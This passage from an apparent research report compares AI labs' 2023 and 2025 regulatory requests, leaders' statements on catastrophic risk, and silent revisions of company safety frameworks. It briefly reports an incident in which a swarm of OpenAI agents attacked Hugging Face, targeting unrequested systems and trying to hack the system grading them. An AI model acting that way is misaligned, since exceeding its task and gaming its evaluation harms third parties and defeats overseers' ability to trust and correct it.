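OpenAI's March letter makes the stronger reading more likely. OpenAI's policy staff had already replaced compulsory tests with voluntary ones in the letter, which they had time to draft without a senator prompting them. OpenAI neither requested a licence nor argued against one there, so the letter alone would have been classed as silent on licensing. Altman's answer in May suggests that OpenAI had left the licence out because it no longer wanted one.

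The letter and the testimony agree closely on state law. Altman said that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules and supported a single, light-touch federal framework. This was welcome to the chair, Senator Cruz, who favored a pause on state AI laws, a proposal Congress took up that summer. But OpenAI had already made the same complaint in its letter two months earlier. Microsoft's Brad Smith also testified in both years, so researchers can compare a second pair of hearings.

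### The asks of 2023 and 2025 side by side

In the table, "new" means the request was not among the company's main ones in 2023, though the company may have made it somewhere. "Dropped" means only that the request is missing in 2025, unless the company's opposition is noted in the entry.

| Company | 2023 ask | 2025 ask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licence from a new agency | None; Altman opposed approval before release | Dropped |
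| OpenAI | Compulsory safety tests before deployment | Voluntary testing (p. 6) | Weakened |
| OpenAI | Independent audits | None | Dropped |
| OpenAI | No main ask on state law | Preemption and liability protection (pp. 6–7) | New |
| Anthropic | Safety tests that new models must pass | Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks (p. 3) | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Compulsory cybersecurity standards | NIST standards, with incentives through federal contracts (p. 6) | Weakened |
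| Anthropic | Disclosure of evaluations and their results | Encouragement to disclose (p. 10) | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Funding for research on testing, with NIST as overseer | Federal testing body, classified computing and expert staff (p. 4) | Strengthened |
| Google | Sector rules, with technical advice from NIST | The same (pp. 7, 10) | Kept |
| Google | No main ask on state law | Preemption for frontier models (p. 5) | New |
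| Meta | None beyond the White House pledges | No restrictions on open models; fair use by executive order | New |
| Microsoft | Licence for models and data centers | None in PYMNTS's summary | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | No main ask on energy | More power and faster permits | New |

OpenAI's position changed the most. By 2025 it was close to Google's 2023 position, which was to have no new regulator and give the Commerce Department a technical role. Google's position on federal rules had hardly changed, though it was blunter, complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" (p. 3). Saying that "the industry" abandoned regulation would be inaccurate for both companies, because it would combine OpenAI's large change with Google's small one.

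Google later suggested in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* that federal policymakers consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization", funded by the industry and overseen by the government. It would be modeled partly on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. This is a much larger concession to central regulation than anything in Google's 2023 comment or its RFI response.

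### How the question shaped the answers

A solicitation effect is the part of an answer that comes from how someone asked the question. The RFI's stated aim of avoiding "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" gave the labs a reason to name some. A lab that did so might have held the same view in 2023 but had no occasion to express it.

The effect shows in the labs' language. OpenAI put a quotation from Trump about "global dominance" at the top of its letter, Google quoted the same executive order in its second paragraph, and Anthropic endorsed America's "dominance and leadership" in its first sentence. The effect on their requests is harder to measure. The RFI clearly left room to ask for rules, since Platformer noted that more than 400 Hollywood figures used it to ask Trump to preserve copyright protections. The Hollywood response was among those that Carvão and colleagues later sorted.

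The written comments of 2023 remove the difference between speech and writing, because in both years a company's staff drafted the response with no senator pressing them. They also allow comparison of several labs across the same two occasions. OpenAI and Google both added preemption to their requests, which the new question, the new government or the growing number of state bills could explain. OpenAI also dropped licensing. Google is a poor control for that change because it had no licensing proposal to drop. Anthropic is a better one because it had supported compulsory rules in 2023 and still included a conditional version in its RFI response, as OpenAI could have done.

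Comparing the two sets of comments exaggerates the change in the labs' positions, because the consultations encouraged opposite kinds of proposals. The NTIA's focus on accountability encouraged proposals for oversight, while the White House RFI sought priority actions for a plan meant to spare companies unnecessary burdens, which encouraged proposals to remove rules. The consultations also differed in scope. The NTIA set numbered questions, whereas the RFI only listed possible topics and let each lab choose its priorities. Energy and government purchasing had little place in a consultation on accountability, so the "new" label on those requests may reflect the difference in scope more than any change of mind.

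Documents that the labs wrote before the RFI also help show whether its wording prompted their proposals. OpenAI described its proposals as "either derived from" its *Economic Blueprint* or, for copyright, updates to it (p. 5). It published the *Blueprint* in January 2025, weeks before the RFI, so the RFI's wording cannot have prompted the proposals. But Trump had already won the election, and OpenAI may have written the *Blueprint* with his administration in mind. In supporting required testing, Anthropic cited its own essay from October 2024, before the election.

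Meta provides the clearest case of what looks like a reframing of the same request. In March 2024, under Biden, Meta (2024) answered an NTIA consultation on open models by citing the United Nations, governments of the Global South and the Sustainable Development Goals as reasons to support them. A year later, in the passages that Platformer quoted, it argued that open models would help America beat China. The newer argument had a precedent. Meta had warned in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, that restrictions would let other countries take the lead, as The Decoder reported at the time. Meta and OpenAI both cited R1 in 2025 as a reason for urgency.

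A stronger test would compare the RFI responses with what the same labs told a government that wanted more regulation during the same months. If a lab also asked that government for lighter rules, the White House's wording would be a poor explanation for the lab's position.

### The final Action Plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 matched many of the labs' requests. Anthropic saw its recommendations reflected in the sections on data-center permits, federal use of AI and safety testing. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a newsletter analysis, found that the plan clearly supported more investment in open models, in line with Meta's main request. The match was looser on state law. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock wrote that the plan seemed to suggest that the Federal Communications Commission could preempt some state AI rules, but he doubted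 that its powers would allow broad preemption. OpenAI and Google had wanted firmer protection from state rules. The plan made no recommendation on copyright, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all raised. The House Science Committee (2026) described the plan as incorporating feedback from more than 10,000 comments, but that does not show which comments changed the plan. Because the administration had already announced its goals, the labs had good reason to request what it seemed likely to grant. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, such as an unusual proposal that appeared first in one lab's submission and then in the plan, but not in the administration's earlier statements.

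## How company leaders have spoken about catastrophic risk since 2023

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman first testified in the Senate, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, and two winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, among the signatories.

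### Who signed, and what they signed

More than 350 people signed the one-sentence statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were among them. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign (IT Brew, 2023), and neither did Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk did not sign either, but he had signed the March open letter that called for a pause (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

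Unlike the March letter, the May statement makes no request. The phrase "global priority" does not specify what governments should do, whom they should bind or how. The statement also gives no probability of extinction and does not explain how it might happen. Its stated aim, in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion" of risks that people found difficult to raise.

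A leader could therefore sign the statement and later favor licensing, voluntary tests or no new law. Only denying that the risk deserved priority would contradict the statement. If the leader stopped mentioning extinction, that would be a drop in salience rather than a contradiction.

### Altman's gentler singularity

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that AI could "cause significant harm to the world". On 10 June 2025, a month after his second Senate hearing, he published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

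He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expected people to adapt and the world to grow much richer. He said a small misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people want, could do a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people use it. His example was the social media feed, which is good at keeping people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. He never mentioned extinction and gave no probability of disaster. He came closest to making a request when he said the world should start a "conversation" about the broad limits within which people may use AI.

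Altman's essay doesn't retract the 2023 statement. It proposes solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But the essay is about abundance, and the danger now takes up a short passage near the end. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanks Altman for sharing his thoughts but objects that he is trying to convince readers everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

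In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025), who sat beside Altman at the 2023 hearing, wrote that Altman "sang an entirely different tune" at the 2025 hearing. He doubted that Altman had ever meant what he said. The public texts show only that Altman gave the danger less space in 2025 and described it in milder terms. They can't establish what he privately believed.

It is also unclear on whose behalf Altman was writing. The essay appeared on his personal blog, but he used "we" to mean OpenAI and, at one point, "the whole industry". OpenAI's submission to the White House that March is better evidence of what the company wanted from government.

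### Amodei's case against dropping the subject

Amodei's long October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was mostly about what AI could do for health, growth and democracy. Compared with his 2023 Senate testimony, it shows the same turn toward optimism as Altman's writing. In June 2025, however, five days before *The Gentle Singularity* appeared, Amodei argued in the New York Times against a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

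On 26 January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought "doomerism", often expressed in exaggerated language, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored real threats. He wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that we are "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

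Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is useful testimony from inside the industry that fashion had changed the discussion of AI risk. He published it before the security incidents of summer 2026 made such warnings easier to give. He was not a neutral observer, since he was placing himself between two camps. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei, accused him in *On The Adolescence of Technology* of caricaturing the more worried camp and failing to call for stronger action. According to Semafor's summary, the essay did call for controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules.

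### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk

The other three leaders wrote less, so their views have to come mainly from interviews and short letters.

Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and he suggested an international body modeled on the UN's climate panel. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he still described the risk of catastrophe as real, though he wouldn't estimate its probability. His position did not obviously soften between the two interviews, but two interviews are limited evidence.

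Zuckerberg started from a less cautious position than Altman. In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Neither letter asked for a binding safety rule. The change was a small step towards caution while Altman was moving the other way, though it would also have suited a company that wanted to keep its best models to itself for commercial reasons.

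Musk kept talking about human extinction while building xAI. At a conference in March 2024, he said there was about a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would end humanity, but that a good outcome was more likely. He had signed a call for a pause in 2023, but he made no request when he gave this estimate.

### Scoring the speeches of an elite

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure this kind of change systematically. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 powerful people in AI, including all five leaders discussed here, and searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. The search found 32 texts. Pérez-Urbina gave each writer an engagement score based on how many words they had written and on how many dates, and kept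 the seven who scored above 0.5: Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Each contributed two texts. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing eligible.

Pérez-Urbina then coded the texts sentence by sentence. Codes such as describing a utopian future or dismissing a concern count towards the doctrine, while codes such as acknowledging a risk or proposing a non-technological remedy count against it. The counts are per 1,000 words, and each code has a weight of one or two. A text's score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against. A second score measures balance by dividing the smaller total by the sum of both.

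Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, had one of the highest scores. Suleyman was the only author whose score fell after the launch of ChatGPT.

These scores depend on the remedies a leader proposes as well as the risks they acknowledge, so they don't measure how much a leader talks about catastrophe. For example, a 1,000-word essay might have four sentences acknowledging that people might lose control of AI and three proposing technical research to prevent it. Each acknowledgment counts one point against techno-supremacy and each technological remedy counts two points toward it, so the essay scores +2. If the three remedies were new laws, it would score −10. A leader who worries constantly about alignment but wants to solve it with better engineering will therefore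 score as a believer in techno-supremacy.

The choice of texts also makes change harder to measure. Where an author had written more than two, Pérez-Urbina preferred a pair of different types, such as a blog post and an opinion piece. This shows more of each author's range, but the type of text changes along with the date. Amodei's earlier text was his remarks on Anthropic's safety framework at the British government's AI Safety Summit, and his later one was *Machines of Loving Grace*. The first was about managing danger and the second about benefits, so a rise was almost certain. Altman's two texts, an article in the Washington Post and an essay on his own site, were written only two months apart in 2024, so they can't show how far he had moved since 2023.

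Pérez-Urbina also warns that differences between an author's texts may reflect the purpose, audience, venue or events of the moment rather than a change of conviction. The same caution should apply to the study's own inference about the March 2023 pause letter, which 18 of the 19 did not sign. Pérez-Urbina treats this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety-first mood of that spring. At least four of the 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Scott) signed the extinction statement two months later, so they may have shared the worry but rejected the pause.

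### The warnings of 2026

Altman still sounded relaxed in mid-2026. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligent AI for the first time in more than a decade. This was after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. One was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer. Altman had described an early version of the same process in *The Gentle Singularity* as a reason to expect faster discoveries.

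Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. He said slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. This appears to conflict with his testimony that year, when he told senators that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. The two statements can be reconciled, since the slowdown he described in 2023 would have been a side effect of strict tests, whereas slowing down was the purpose of his 2026 plan. Even so, researchers should code his 2023 position from the 2023 text, not from his later account.

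Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Musk answered "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These endorsements included few commitments. Altman promised to copy one measure, giving independent evaluators the access of an employee, and Musk promised nothing. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

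Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, as quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", much as Amodei had in January. Amodei's requests were more specific than Altman's, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The table compares the 2026 statements with the earlier ones.

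| Text | Harm named | Likelihood | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | None given | None |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Lost jobs, misaligned systems | None given | A "conversation" about limits |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | AI seizing power, repression by autocracies, biological weapons | Plausible but not inevitable | Export controls, safety research, transparency rules |
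| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | A swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies and between governments |
| Altman at the UN, September 2026 | Loss of control, power in too few hands | "Could" happen | Decisions by accountable governments, international cooperation |
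| Amodei at the UN, September 2026 | Loss of control, biological weapons, a risk to all humanity | Depends on how well people manage AI | A ban on using AI for biological weapons, shared testing standards, incident reporting |

### Whether the fall in risk language lasted

Altman talked less about catastrophic risk for a time. The decline shows in his essays from September 2024 and had ended by September 2026, when he was again describing a danger on the scale of the one in the 2023 statement. Amodei wrote more about benefits in 2024 but never stopped warning about the risk. There are too few comparable texts by Hassabis and Musk to show a trend, and Zuckerberg had rarely used such language.

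The audience partly explains why leaders returned to talking about catastrophic risk, as it partly explained why they had talked about it less. The Security Council had met to discuss the dangers of AI, and its French chair wanted an international framework. But the American government did not want one. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Trump told the General Assembly the day before the briefing that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In 2025 the labs had echoed the White House's language in their submissions, and now two of their leaders were publicly at odds with it. Amodei's essay and Altman's reply also came before the UN meeting, and neither man had been obliged to speak.

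Some readers have suspected throughout that the warnings are a sales tactic. The Los Angeles Times asked in 2023 whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and Alberto lists the same reading of Amodei's September essay, which appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful does advertise its power. But this motive cannot by itself explain why the warnings came and went, because OpenAI also had products to sell and money to raise in 2025, when Altman was warning less.

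All of this evidence comes from leaders who chose when and where to speak. When a company doesn't answer a consultation by the deadline, the gap is visible, but Hassabis has no deadline for publishing an essay. A leader's opinion also may not commit the company to anything. Statements that do are worth coding separately. For example, when Altman and Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators, they made commitments for OpenAI and Anthropic that outsiders could later check.

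### Comparing estimates of doom

Leaders' estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to compare because they refer to different events. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, and he included misuse by people and conflict between states. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That is the top of his earlier range, but the later phrase is vaguer and could cover outcomes that the earlier one left out. Musk's 10 or 20 percent was for the end of humanity, a much narrower event than a civilizational catastrophe, so the similar figures don't imply that the two men are similarly worried.

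A leader's estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on what they assume people will do about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay that also outlined a federal AI law, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". On that view, a leader's estimate could fall because they expect stricter rules, even if they think the technology is just as dangerous as before.

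## Tracking commitments removed or rewritten on company websites

A company can edit its website at any time, whereas its chief executive's Senate testimony stays in the transcript. The best-known outside record of earlier versions is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated captures of public web pages. A researcher can compare captures to show that a company dropped a commitment, and roughly when, even if the company never mentioned it.

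Like the White House pledges, most commitments on these sites concern the company's own conduct, so dropping one does not change a lab's position on any bill. The edits still matter because the labs presented some of these promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived. If a lab drops such a promise and also asks for lighter rules, anyone who looks only at its requests to government will underestimate how far it has retreated from what it offered in 2023.

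### How the comparison works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect every capture of the page from the period, along with any older versions that the company keeps on its own site.
2. Strip out the page furniture, such as menus, footers and cookie notices.
3. Compare each version with the next, line by line. Software can mark the differences.
4. Classify each difference as a removal, a weakening, a strengthening, an addition or a mere rewording.
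5. Search the company's other pages for the missing text, in case it moved.
6. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and record whether it mentions the change.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a procedure like this on the labs' safety frameworks. Zhu also stored a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that other researchers can confirm they have the same document.

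Researchers can easily skip the search for moved text, which can lead to a false finding. On its transparency hub, where it reports on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2024) wrote "we work with" outside organizations that test its models. In the edition of 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed this to "we have worked with". Elsewhere in that edition, it still wrote in the present tense that it collaborates with the British and American government institutes on independent testing, so the change of tense alone does not show that the practice had ended.

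Many other differences between versions are false alarms. A redesign can reorder every paragraph on a page without changing a commitment. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, so "safety" appears less often on any page that lists the institute. Software can also report deletions that no reader would have seen. Zhu found that the text extracted from OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained one passage twice because the PDF had a duplicate text layer, while the text from the June file contained it once.

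Missing captures make deletions hard to date. If the archive saved a page on 1 January and 1 March, and a sentence appears only in the first capture, the company could have deleted it on any day in between. The captures can't show whether the deletion came before or after Trump took office on 20 January. Companies can also withdraw old versions that no archive has saved. Anthropic describes four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, in the document's changelog, but it has removed the first three from the site that hosted them. Zhu therefore couldn't check Anthropic's description of the changes.

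### Anthropic and the White House commitments

Anthropic's voluntary commitments hub listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months when it launched, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a non-profit that logs edits to AI companies' policy pages, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 White House commitments from the hub. The deleted text included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic apparently gave no notice of the deletion. It kept another set of Biden-era promises about AI-generated sexual images.

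The timing looked suspicious because Trump had told agencies in January to promote AI "free from ideological bias", which made a pledge to study discrimination awkward to display. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project on X, "This isn't a change in substance", and said that the company was working on a fix and still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, though he doesn't say so in the words it quotes.

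Anthropic appears to have made the fix Clark promised. In the hub's 28 August 2025 edition, it listed the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of promises. Another archived edition has them in the same place, but its date is unreliable. Its heading reads "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", although the text mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025. Anthropic could have produced this edition just before the deletion or after the fix.

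The July 2026 edition is harder to interpret because a plain-text copy of the page leaves out the list itself. The copy has the heading "List of Voluntary Commitments" and an introductory sentence, but the entries load separately when someone opens the page in a browser. A researcher who compared this copy with the August 2025 PDF would conclude that Anthropic had deleted all eight sets of promises. The copy doesn't show whether the White House commitments were still on the list that month.

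Each section of the hub also ends with a line of "related commitments", and in July 2026 none of these lines included the 2023 White House pledges. This isn't evidence of a second removal, because the lines in the misdated edition don't include them either, even though the pledges were on that edition's list. The hub still covered the subjects of the two deleted pledges in July 2026. Anthropic wrote there that it researches discriminatory outputs and shares information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum.

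Anthropic now keeps archived copies of the hub for each half-year since January 2025 and links to them at the bottom of the page. These copies help track slow changes, but one copy per half-year can easily miss a deletion that lasts a few weeks. The archived editions from 2025 and earlier all include the pledges, so without the Midas Project's monitoring, someone checking Anthropic's archive would have had no reason to think the pledges had ever been missing.

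Some changes between the misdated edition and the July 2026 edition had little to do with the White House. In the earlier edition, Anthropic promised not to train on users' data by default, whereas in the later one customers "can choose to opt-out". The hub has no changelog entry for this weakening, but Anthropic had announced the new consumer terms separately in August 2025. All three editions record Anthropic's endorsement of the CREATE AI Act, which would give a national computing resource for researchers a permanent basis in law.

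An edit to the hub can also change Anthropic's answers in documents that refer to it. In April 2025 the company filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, under a G7 code of conduct for AI. Asked how it classifies risks, it referred readers to the hub's "Risk Identification" section. In the misdated edition of the hub, that section named two capability thresholds, for mass-casualty weapons and for autonomous AI research. By July 2026 Anthropic had added misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and narrowed the weapons threshold to chemical and biological weapons, which changed its answer to the OECD without any edit to the report.

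### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's military rule

Google adopted its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that replaced this list with a general promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

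Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote a blog post about Google's revision the same day. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They described the principles as updated but did not list the promises Google had dropped, so readers would not learn from the post that the ban on weapons was gone. Google also left its 2018 announcement online, with a note pointing to the new version. Someone who searched Google's sites for the deleted wording would find it there and might think the pledge was still in force.

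Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses. OpenAI rewrote the page on 10 January, and The Intercept reported two days later that the phrase was gone. OpenAI's note on the revision said that it had made the policies clearer and more specific to each service, but did not indicate that the rule on military use had changed. The new text still banned using the service to develop weapons or harm people. However, OpenAI told reporters that some national security uses fit its mission, and gave as an example its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI had therefore narrowed the rule, not just removed an overlapping ban, a year before the change of administration.

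The evidence on OpenAI's mission is weaker. In its tax return for 2023, the non-profit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it dropped "safely" and "unconstrained" and gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". But the new sentence closely follows one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so OpenAI may simply have copied its best-known wording onto the form. Someone who compared only the two returns could mistake that wording for a change in position.

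### The silent revision rate

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often companies change commitments without saying so. Zhu's study is the first systematic attempt to measure this. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and from these Zhu took 12 pairs of consecutive versions containing 710 commitments.

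Zhu checked whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved each commitment, and whether it had added new ones. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who is responsible, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu then classified how openly each change was disclosed, using only the developer's own account. A change is announced if the account identifies it, or a specific class that includes it, and gives the direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class but not what happened to it, and silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

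Microsoft only partly announced one change in the 2026 revision of its framework. The company used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

The silent revision rate comes in two forms. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

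- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

For eight of the 12 pairs, the company had published an account of its revisions. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 252/392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 118/392, or 30 percent. The other four pairs have no rate because they are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

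The table gives the results for the six frontier labs. It leaves out the South Korean company Naver and an xAI revision with a single material change. The last column covers only commitments that were already in the framework.

| Revision | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
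| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 34 | No account | No account | 63% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 9 | No account | No account | 25% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
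| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |

Across all 12 pairs, 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, or 78 percent counting only revisions up to the end of 2025. So the labs were loosening their own frameworks while OpenAI and Anthropic were asking government for less.

The 75 percent of changes that weakened or removed a commitment leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48 percent. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it had become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the original 75 percent falls to 70 percent. Every commitment counts equally, so dropping a pause on training has the same weight as holding a review meeting less often.

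Some of the weakened commitments cover subjects that the labs also raised with government. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The 2025 version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions it. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Google DeepMind dropped the figure in September 2025 and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels.

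Developers mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but were vaguer about the weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. Zhu's statistical test for the strict gap treats all the changes as independent, although many come from the same revision. The strict gap does appear in seven of the eight pairs, which is reassuring, but in four of them it is based on four or fewer strengthenings.

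Longer changelogs were not much more informative. The strict rate fell somewhat as the number of separate items in a changelog rose, but hardly varied with word count. Eight pairs are too few to be confident about either pattern.

Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Nearly all of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework and kept the label "version 1.1". The original covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement covered only those that exceed them, so readers can't tell from the version number alone which models the framework covered.

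### How far to trust the rate

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 produced one correction. The model then coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. No human coded independently of Zhu, who designed the codebook and had a hypothesis to test. The later checks also used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

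The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after the re-examination, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes, and their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was announced or partially announced. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58.

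The result also depends on how finely Zhu divides a document. If a company splits one promise into three and describes the change in a single vague line, the count of silent changes triples. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Zhu had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether 64 percent is high for documents of this kind. Companies might be just as vague when they revise privacy policies.

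Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of the eight revisions to its policy. Zhu gives these five a rate of zero, since readers can see every change, and leaves them out of the pooled figures. To test this, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, which had five material changes. The redline marked all five. Without it, Anthropic's changelog and version history identified three, named the subject of a fourth (the use of internal feedback on its risk reports) without saying what had changed, and omitted the fifth, which affected the internal models those reports must cover. The strict rate counts both the fourth and fifth changes, giving 2/5, or 40 percent. The lenient rate counts only the fifth, giving 1/5, or 20 percent.

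A redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, so Zhu wants the law to require a list of each material change and its direction. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must explain how and why theirs changed. A company could meet either requirement with a vague line like Microsoft's.

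### Anthropic's pause pledge

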